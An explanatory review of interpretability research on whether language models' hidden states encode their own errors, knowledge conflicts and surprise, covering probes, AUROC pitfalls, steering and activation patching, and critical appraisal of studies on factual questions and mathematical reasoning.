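# Internal Representations of Error and Contradiction in Language Models

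## What does it mean for a language model to represent an error internally?

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers that users don't see. Anyone with the model's weights can record them. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, study whether these numbers carry information about mistakes, such as that the answer being written is probably wrong or that the text the model is processing conflicts with something it learned or expected. The numbers could carry this information even when the written output shows no sign of it.

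The question matters in practice for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Suppose an agent runs a command that returned forty file names yesterday. Someone moved a folder overnight, so the command now returns an empty list. The agent writes that no files need processing and continues with its plan. The transcript shows that the agent did not react, but it cannot show whether the empty list produced different internal activity than an ordinary result would have.

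Failures of this type happen in deployed systems. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a stored web error page for real content and produced a confident, fabricated analysis. People reading that system's output were the first to catch 70% of its silent failures. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) finds that models tend to trust tool results that are wrong but carry no error message. It scores separately whether an agent treats a result as a problem, whether it then acts differently, and whether the environment ends up in the right state. All three scores measure behaviour, so an agent could do badly on all of them and still have computed internally that the result was odd.

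### Hidden states and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". At each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the position of "in" receives information from "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, high for "Louisiana" and low for "aardvark", so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that list.

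The list at one layer for one token is a hidden state. Layers do not overwrite it. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, and the running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, write it (leaving out some rescaling steps) as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ

where h_0 is the token's starting list, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the attention step and the small network at layer k. Because the stream is a sum, something an early layer writes stays available further up unless a later layer cancels it. It can also sit there unread. That possibility causes most of the trouble in interpreting the experiments.

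### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. To build one for errors, researchers put questions with known answers to a model, mark each reply correct or wrong, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did this for four models on ten datasets. The usual probe is linear:

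p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. With a toy hidden state h = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for wrong answers and low for correct ones, without changing the language model. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it a given state lies. Some researchers find a direction without training a probe. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), for example, subtracts the average state of failed attempts from the average state of successful ones.

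A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidents of its training data, so it has to be tested on questions that were not in that data. Splitting the data answer by answer is not enough. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that earlier results on the same model were too high because examples built from the same source item were in both the training and test sets. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer on separate validation data, whereas *A Heckler in the Hidden State* reports the best score over all layers on the same data used to choose the layer, which inflates the result somewhat. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence about the hidden states.

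The choice of training examples also affects what a probe learns. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that a model's correct answers come mostly from questions it can answer, and its wrong answers mostly from questions it cannot. A probe trained on these answers may learn to distinguish the two kinds of question and be poor at judging a particular answer. To avoid this, they used only questions that the model answered correctly when it always chose the most probable next token, then sampled more randomly until it gave a wrong answer to the same question. They did not test whether this problem occurred in their own setting, but their reasoning seems sound.

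Probing requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers have only for open-weight models. The models in these three question-answering studies, by Orgad, Gekhman and Kirin, have roughly one to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems, so the numerical results may not hold for those systems.

### Scoring a probe, and what difficulty does to the score

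The standard metric is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random wrong case a higher score than a random correct one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four wrong–correct pairs (all but 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC is more informative than plain accuracy when errors are rare. On one set of school mathematics problems, Kirin's model got 94% of its readable answers right, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 94% accurate, but its AUROC would have been 0.5. AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a user would face at a given threshold.

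AUROC also depends heavily on which cases are paired. For example, a model might answer an easy question correctly in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in only one of ten. A detector that ignores the answers and gives 0.8 to every attempt at the hard question and 0.2 to every attempt at the easy one reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty attempts, counting ties as half. A pooled comparison like this one draws correct and wrong cases from different questions or tasks. A within-question comparison pairs correct and wrong attempts only if they are at the same question, and the same detector then has an AUROC of 0.5. For agents, the equivalent is a within-task comparison, which uses repeated attempts at one task.

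Kirin's results include both measures. A probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on a set of logic puzzles reached a pooled AUROC of 0.683. A baseline that used only the probabilities of the written tokens and simple facts about each puzzle reached 0.681. When a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question were compared, the probe ranked the correct one higher in 74% of pairs and the baseline did so in 52%. Question difficulty could therefore explain much of the pooled score but none of the within-question score. The within-question test has less data to work with because it only counts questions that the model answered both correctly and incorrectly, and all 73 pairs came from 43 questions.

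### Three kinds of mismatch

"The model represents an error" can describe three different situations. The first is that the model's own answer or action is likely to be wrong, like the agent's conclusion that no files need processing. The second is a knowledge conflict, where a prompt disagrees with what the model learned in training, or two things it learned disagree with each other. For example, a manual page might give a familiar command the opposite of its usual meaning. The third is surprise, where the input differs from what the model expected at that point. Training doesn't determine how many files this folder holds, but the empty list is surprising if yesterday's listing is still in the agent's context, because that listing makes an empty reply improbable.

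Each of these can easily occur without the others. A random password is surprising but contradicts nothing. If a document repeats a false claim ten times, the eleventh repetition is easy to predict, but it conflicts with what the model learned in training as much as the first did. A model can also multiply two long numbers incorrectly when nothing in the prompt is unusual. We therefore need further evidence before concluding that a probe that detects wrong quiz answers also detects changed folders.

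### Four standards of evidence

The least demanding claim about any of these mismatches is that a probe can decode it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. Weak decodability means the probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Strong decodability means it still works, without retraining, after the experimenter changes the inputs in ways that should change the answer. The gap between the two can be large. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an early truthfulness probe whose accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences.

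A stronger claim is that the hidden states reveal something beyond the text or the question. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a probe can usually decode whatever is plain in the text. If a tool replies "permission denied", a keyword search finds the problem without access to the model. A probe should therefore be compared with a reader that has only the text. In Kirin's within-question test, a separate language model trained to read the same 48 tokens scored 0.719, compared with the probe's 0.740, so most of the probe's signal was probably in the text. Privileged knowledge is what would remain after such a comparison, namely information about a model's own correctness that its hidden states hold and another model's do not.

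Neither claim implies that the signal changes what the model does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that adds three numbers. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two, and a probe decodes that sum perfectly. But the output weight on that unit is zero, and the answer comes entirely from another unit, which adds all three numbers directly. The same thing happens in networks that weren't built to demonstrate it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. A probe could decode the count from some final-layer states, but replacing those states no longer affected the prediction. The paper also found middle-layer states that flipped the prediction when replaced, even though probes recovered little from them.

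The remaining standard is that the model can report the signal. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a model may produce "I could be mistaken" as a stock phrase. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state internally, and the report must draw on that representation rather than translate the state directly into words. To test this, Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, into the hidden states of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The best of them, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (both since superseded), detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most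 favourable layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and did not directly demonstrate the last condition. An inserted concept also differs from an error signal that arises by itself, and the experiment did not test whether a model could report such a signal.

### Steering and activation patching

To find out whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers change it and watch. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state while the model runs:

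h_new = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The direction can be a probe's own weights, or the difference between average hidden states in two conditions. For the agent with the moved folder, one could subtract its average state after ordinary replies from its average state after anomalous ones, then add the difference after a normal reply. If the agent then starts to check the path, the direction influences its actions. It might do so in an unintended way, since a strong push can disturb several computations at once. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction found on one task may fail on another. If steering has no effect, that is some evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, but not proof. Kirin tried steering along probe-derived directions and could not improve the model's answers, and compares the signal to a fuel gauge, whose needle can be moved without adding fuel.

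Activation patching replaces hidden states with states from another run. The experimenter runs the agent once on the full listing and once on the empty one, copies the state at one layer and token from one run into the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect is M(original) − M(patched), where M is a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model favours checking the path over continuing. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the difference between the runs affects the output. Patching has the advantage of using states the model actually produced, but a whole state carries everything that differs between the two runs, including the file names. A narrower version swaps only the state's component along the probe's direction.

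One can also delete that part and see whether the model performs worse. If it does, the deleted information probably mattered. The model may hold a second copy elsewhere if its performance doesn't drop.

### Why "knows" claims more than "can predict"

A probe's success at predicting errors shows how well a classifier performs on a dataset. Saying that the model "knows it is wrong" implies that the model itself uses information about the error. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that internal activity represents a property: the activity carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activity can in principle misrepresent the property. The third criterion allows a representation to explain failures. For example, an internal error signal that appeared on a correct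 answer and led the model to abandon it would be a misrepresentation.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief to be coherent and uniform as well as accurate and used by the model. Coherence means that a state marking a sentence as true also marks its negation as false, and uniformity means that the same decoding works across subjects. They treat all four criteria as matters of degree. By these criteria, a probe that separates the agent's failed steps from its successful ones would not show that the agent knew the folder had moved, since the probe might rely on a correlation between short replies and the failures that follow them. To support the claim that the agent knew, the signal would have to persist when the wording or the tool changes, be absent when a folder is supposed to be empty, and affect the agent's next command when altered.

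## Can a model's wrong answers be read from its hidden states?

A model's wrong answers to short factual questions and simple sums can often be read from its hidden states. Probes on open-weight models mostly reach an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 when the test questions resemble the training questions. It is less clear how much a probe adds to what you can already tell from the prompt and the model's output, and two studies from 2026 suggest it adds little.

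### Early work

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for the chance that their own answers were correct. The replies were fairly well calibrated, so answers rated at 80% were right about 80% of the time. In the same year, Burns and colleagues searched for a truth direction without labels, using a projection of the hidden states that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) later showed that arbitrary features can meet this condition. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels to train a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones by their hidden states. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported linear directions that separated true from false statements and still worked on other datasets, including negated sentences.

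Wording alone does not seem to explain that last result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained predictors that saw only short word sequences, and they did worse than chance on the new datasets. One dataset repeats another's pairs of cities and countries with "not" inserted, so word cues learned from one give the wrong answer on the other. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues object instead that the early studies relied on unrealistic synthetic statements. The studies below mostly use answers the models wrote themselves.

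### Where in an answer the signal appears

Orgad and colleagues let their models answer at any length, so a model asked for the capital of Connecticut might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continue. Earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the question or response. Orgad and colleagues instead used a language model to find the exact answer tokens ("Hartford" in this example), which determine whether the answer is correct regardless of what follows, and trained probes on those tokens.

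They found much the same pattern in nearly all datasets and models. A probe predicts errors fairly well at the end of the question, less well as the response begins, and best at the exact answer. Its performance then drops and partly recovers towards the end of the response. The state at the end of the question comes before the answer, so it is identical whether the model then answers correctly or not. The state at "Hartford" reflects the answer itself. The signal is weaker at the last token, which may be a full stop, probably because information about the answer is less useful there for predicting what comes next.

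The table gives their AUROCs for two models on three datasets: trivia questions, sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and arithmetic word problems. The first column of numbers is computed without a probe, from the lowest score the model gave to any of the exact answer tokens when generating the answer.

| Model and dataset | Output score, exact answer | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer |
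|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, arithmetic | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, arithmetic | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

On trivia, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral, but by only 0.02 for Llama. The probe's advantage over the model's output score varies even more, from 0.04 for Llama on trivia to 0.39 for Mistral on Winobias. These comparisons are all pooled, so question difficulty may account for part of each score.

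Some kinds of error are also easier to read from hidden states than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each trivia question and trained further probes to recognise how the responses varied. The probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 on questions where the model kept repeating one wrong answer. This matters in practice because resampling doesn't expose repeated errors either. On Winobias the probes recognised repeated errors much better (0.79 to 0.90), so the weakness may be specific to factual recall.

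### Predicting an error before the answer begins

The end-of-question scores in the table suggest that a system could get a warning of a wrong answer before the model writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied this in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question and used the difference between the average states before correct and before wrong answers as their direction.

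The direction learned from trivia reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on other trivia questions, 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in, and 0.78 to 0.86 on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps, it reached only 0.50 to 0.60. The hidden states may still carry information about those problems, since directions trained on each dataset separately gave decent results on that dataset's own test questions. In a problem with several steps, the model can also make a mistake at a step it has not yet reached when the question ends, and no probe at that point could fully predict this.

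Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on numerical summaries of the questions' text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, without using the tested model's internals. For five of the six models, this classifier predicted errors on trivia better than the probe did (0.852 against 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B). So on familiar kinds of question, much of what the probe picks up could be a property of the question. But the classifier did badly on new kinds of question, scoring between 0.34 and 0.53 on the sums, so the probe's direction must capture something that carries over better.

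The signal may be something like confidence, or familiarity with the subject. When Mistral 7B gave people's birth years, the correct answers with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. "I don't know" replies scored low. Such a signal predicts errors on average but misses mistakes about famous people. A model's stated confidence was usually a worse predictor than the probe, although the 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence was better on sums (0.913 against 0.835).

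### Transfer between kinds of task

The failure on GSM8K is one case of a more general problem. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but they don't by themselves show a general truth signal, because the researchers counted a reversed ranking as a success. This turned an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so no score could fall below 0.5. On the other datasets, the probes' AUROCs were little better than those of the model's output scores. Probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or commonsense problems.

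Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked at the geometry behind this failure in five models with one to eight billion parameters. They took fifty questions, each with one correct answer and several wrong ones, added each answer to its question, and recorded the hidden state at the final token about two thirds of the way through the layers. The correctness direction is the average difference:

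δ = (1/50) Σ [h(Qᵢ, correct) − mean of h(Qᵢ, wrong)], for i from 1 to 50

Here h(Qᵢ, correct) is the hidden state for question i followed by its correct answer, scaled to length one. An answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state and δ. Subtracting the hidden states for wrong answers is essential. When Armstrong and colleagues instead subtracted the state for the question with no answer, the direction mostly indicated whether an answer was present, and choosing answers with it was usually less accurate than choosing them by the model's output probabilities.

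They computed separate directions for school science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured the cosine between each pair, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most cosines were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. Averages over fifty examples are noisy, and noise makes directions look less alike than they are, so the real separation is probably smaller. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found much the same with thousands of examples per dataset. Their directions for narrow topics were mostly perpendicular, with cities and birth years as the main exception.

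A probe can lower accuracy when applied to a different kind of task. Using the direction derived from science questions made three models 11 to 27 percentage points less accurate at choosing natural endings for sentences than using their output probabilities alone.

Training probes on more varied data may help them transfer to new tasks. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) assembled over 40 datasets from 17 kinds of task and tested its probes on tasks they had not seen. A probe that transfers well might still be combining several skill-specific signals, so its success would not show that the model has a single notion of truth. Good performance on trivia is weak evidence that a probe will detect mistakes in a new setting, such as an agent's tool calls.

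### Right answers that the model does not write

A probe may also favour a correct answer over the wrong one the model usually gives. Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral 7B which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" in 29 of 30 samples and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, only once, but the probe chose "Blaenavon".

The average gains are less striking than examples like this one. For the version of Mistral without instruction training, using the probe to choose among 30 samples gave 62% accuracy on trivia, about the same as the 63% for the model's single most probable answer. On arithmetic problems, the probe raised accuracy from 25% to 60%, but taking the most frequent answer would have raised it to 49%. Gains within particular groups of questions also need careful interpretation. On trivia questions that the model mostly got wrong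 but sometimes got right, the probe raised accuracy from 3% to 27%, but a random choice among the samples reached 20%, because the group contains only questions on which the usual answer is wrong. The same group on Winobias gives better evidence for the probe, which reached 70%, compared with 30% for random choice.

Gekhman and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to some way of scoring answers:

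K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

K only compares answers to the same question, so question difficulty cannot inflate it. Knowledge counts as hidden if a score computed from hidden states gives a higher K than every score computed from the model's outputs.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, and its probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. They then showed the model each candidate and scored it by the probability the model gave to the word "True". These scores ranked five pairs correctly. A linear probe ranked all eight correctly, but it gave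 "Volvo" a score of only 0.08, just above the 0.065 it gave "BMW Group". A detector that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected every candidate here, but K doesn't reflect this because it measures only whether the order is right.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe's K was higher than the best output score's for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70, but ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, the gap was 12.5%.

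When none of the 1,000 samples contained the correct answer, Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked such an answer above every wrong one. A preference for answers the model finds probable cannot explain this, because it would have counted against an answer the model never produced. The practical benefit is limited because the probe can only choose among answers the model produces. Using it this way raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers would have raised it to 32.0%.

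The paper calls the 40% gap between its probe and the models' output scores a lower bound, because a better probe might widen it. But a better output score might narrow it, and the paper tested only three. Asking Llama whether each answer was true already closed much of its gap.

Every arithmetic problem has exactly one right answer, so researchers can look for that answer directly in a model's hidden states. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and Sachan did this with three-digit additions such as 652 + 185. They trained some probes to predict the first digit the model would write and others to predict the first digit of the true sum. Both kinds worked, even on problems the model got wrong. A detector that combined both kinds of information predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer was correct. The detector also carried over to written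 reasoning on word problems that need only addition, which is closer to the long reasoning covered in the next section.

The result establishes that the hidden states contain enough information to detect the error, but not that the model computed the right sum and then wrote a different one. The numbers to be added are in the prompt, so a probe that can decode 652 and 185 from the hidden state may be able to do part of the addition itself, especially if it only has to produce the first digit.

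Something similar may occur outside quizzes. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) estimated economic statistics from the hidden states of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on a few dozen known values often gave better estimates than the language model's written answers, particularly for less common statistics. The linear model also learns what typical figures look like from the known values, an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge. But the gain persisted in a version that used no known values of the statistic being estimated.

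### How much a probe adds to the model's output

A probe's apparent advantage depends on the baseline it is compared with. Armstrong and colleagues used a single output score as their baseline, the length-adjusted probability that the model assigns to each answer's text given the question. Their correctness direction raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on science questions from 48% to 80%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the text probabilities. They concluded that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its output.

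The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because its baseline is weak. The probability of an answer's text depends partly on how common its wording is, and it is computed without the model comparing the options. Gekhman and colleagues found that asking a model whether each answer was true ranked the answers better than text probabilities did, for every model and kind of question in their main experiment. A gain over text probabilities therefore does not by itself show that the hidden states contain more than the output could reveal.

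The direction also did not help with answers the model wrote freely. Using it to choose among five generated answers to trivia questions changed accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%. Armstrong and colleagues attributed this to format, because the generated answers varied in length and wording while the calibration answers were short and uniform.

The direction's largest gains came on TruthfulQA, but they may partly reflect the style of the answers. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) shows that six surface features of the text are enough to separate many of TruthfulQA's correct answers from its wrong ones. A direction calibrated on fifty TruthfulQA examples could pick up the same features. Such a direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 38 to 52 points, while one calibrated on science questions added only 5 to 13, as one would expect if much of the gain came from style.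 Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned version of the dataset that would allow a direct test.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the added value directly. They first built the best error detector they could without hidden states, using the prompt, the answer's text and form, the model's output scores, and its agreement with itself over repeated samples. Then they added a hidden-state probe and recorded the change:

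gain = AUROC(outputs + hidden states) − AUROC(outputs)

One task was to recall the catalogue numbers of known cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer was wrong if the number did not exist. The gain was 0.002 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.004 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It could not have been much larger, because most errors could be detected from the number alone (with an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen). Multiple-choice questions are a better test, and the gains there were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of its response, which is small, but the confidence interval excludes zero.

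*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found an even weaker signal. Using hidden states to predict whether an answer was correct improved on the best baseline built from the prompt by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the variation between test sets. On obscure questions, hidden states did slightly worse than the baseline. The paper contrasts this with refusal to answer. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must contain whatever produces the refusal. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and a model can produce a wrong answer without computing anything that marks it as wrong.

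## Do models register mistakes in their own reasoning, and can that correct them?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an early mistake can make everything that follows wrong. If the hidden states registered the mistake when it happened, a model could in principle go back and correct it. Probes can predict whether reasoning will end in a wrong answer, usually better than the model's stated confidence does. But much of the signal they detect seems to reflect how hard the problem is, and attempts to improve reasoning by altering that signal have mostly failed. Researchers have had more success using it to decide when a model should stop reasoning and which of several attempts to keep.

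### Confident wrong solutions

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) claim in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models detect their own reasoning errors internally while expressing confidence in them. They had nine open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset in numbered steps. They then trained a linear probe on 100 problems to predict, from the hidden state at the last token of each solution, whether the final answer was wrong.

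For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.953. Sampling five solutions and measuring how well they agreed gave 0.823. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 gave only 0.674, because its ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. In one problem it got wrong, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day. The model correctly calculated 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. It rated its confidence 5, while the probe estimated a 0.932 probability of error.

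Anyone who reads that solution can find the mistake. The example shows that the hidden state holds information missing from the model's rating, but not that the information is missing from the text.

The scores also vary a lot between models. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the 100 problems and tests on the rest, the AUROC was above 0.9 for five of the nine models but between 0.67 and 0.76 for three others. On separate problems, the score for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 0.918 to 0.724. The highest score, 0.977 for the 72-billion-parameter model, was not checked on separate problems. Oddly, that model solved only 33% of its problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model solved 53%. The limit of 512 tokens per solution may be responsible. If it cut solutions off before the answer and these counted as wrong, a probe at the last token could succeed partly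 by recognising unfinished text. The paper does not report how many solutions were cut off.

Yuan and colleagues did test for problem difficulty. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the 3-billion-parameter model, 18 problems had both kinds, and the average probe score was 0.481 for wrong solutions and 0.278 for correct ones. That gap is d = 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, we can convert it:

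AUROC = Φ(d/√2) ≈ 0.65

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So a large part of the 0.953 probably came from telling hard problems from easy ones. Two other models had similar gaps, but the 14-billion-parameter model had almost none (0.13). For a model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the gap even went slightly the wrong way, though with only 14 usable problems this could be chance.

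### How early the signal appears

The claim that models conceal their errors depends on results from the first step of each solution. A probe on the hidden state after that step scored 0.787, while a classifier trained on the step's text scored 0.590. Yuan and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that the hidden states contain information that the text does not.

The comparison is too weak to support this. The text classifier uses weighted word counts, so it cannot follow a calculation. It also had only the first step, whereas the hidden state reflects the problem as well. The probe's 95% interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840, and its lower end is close to the text classifier's score. In the same test, a probe on the whole solution reached 0.800, far below the headline 0.953. The first step seems to contain nearly the whole signal only when compared with this lower figure.

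*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports an even earlier signal. After Qwen3-8B had generated only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether its answer would be correct. The model solved 85.1% of the 750 easy MATH problems and 32.1% of the 750 hard ones, so knowing only which group a problem came from would give an AUROC of 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, but these scores still compare different problems, so they may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

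The probe's performance seemed to decline later in the reasoning, but David shows that this is a selection effect. Short solutions to easy problems have ended by that point, so mostly hard problems remain in the sample. The 512-token limit also complicates the result, because 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached it. If unfinished solutions counted as wrong, as they presumably did, the probe partly predicts which problems need long solutions. Kirin measured the effect of a token limit on school mathematics problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of the answers counted as correct, compared with 94% of the readable answers with a limit of 448.

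Kirin also tested early prediction with better controls. The model in this study is looped, meaning that it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. On the first set of logic puzzles, a probe on the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet stated an answer reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the written tokens. On the second set, described earlier, the baseline also included facts about each puzzle. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC only from 0.681 to 0.734, and the interval for the gain includes zero.

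The probe could still separate correct from wrong answers to the same puzzle, but it may mostly recognise solutions that reach an answer early. The wrong solution reached its answer sooner than the correct one in 78% of the 237 available pairs. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. It was right in 53% of pairs on school mathematics and 57% on a related model, neither clearly better than chance. Tests in mathematics have also found no privileged knowledge.

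### Four attempts at correction

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to improve accuracy in two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They began with steering, and subtracted the probe's direction from the hidden states during generation:

h_new = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's list of weights scaled to length one, so h·ŵ measures how far the state lies along the error direction. Setting α to 1 removes that component, and setting it to 8 reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. The best gain was 4 percentage points, for the larger model at α = 8. The same setting lowered the smaller model's score by 6 points.

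They then generated 12 solutions to each problem and used the probe to choose one. For the smaller model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most frequent answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of the problems. In a third attempt, the researchers asked the models to review their solutions and correct any errors, which lowered accuracy by 3 points. When the researchers asked only about solutions they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point.

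The last attempt was activation patching on problems that the model solved only some of the time. The researchers replaced hidden states with states from a correct solution, or blended the two. They also tried subtracting the error direction on these problems.

| Change to the hidden states | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Full replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Blend with 30% from the correct solution | 52% | 20% |
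| Blend with 50% from the correct solution | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They may be right, but these experiments do not establish it, because choosing among finished solutions and asking for a review both leave the signal unchanged and so cannot test what it causes. The probe's poor choices among the 12 solutions, which all answer the same question, suggest that it is weak even as a diagnostic when it cannot use differences in difficulty between questions.

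Patching changes the error signal, but it also changes everything else in the state. A half-and-half blend may be a state that the model never produces on its own. Full replacement changes the error signal more than a blend does, yet it did less damage, so the collapse to 0% probably has little to do with the error signal.

In a more specific test, which subtracted the error direction, the larger model's score rose from 33% to 47%. All of that model's scores in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the test used 15 problems and that the model solved two more of them. This is too little data to show an effect or rule one out.

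The four attempts report only accuracy, which may also be the wrong thing to measure. An internal error signal could make a model go back over a step or lower its stated confidence without making its next calculation any better. One could test this by changing the signal and counting how often the model does either.

### Other ways of steering a model's reasoning

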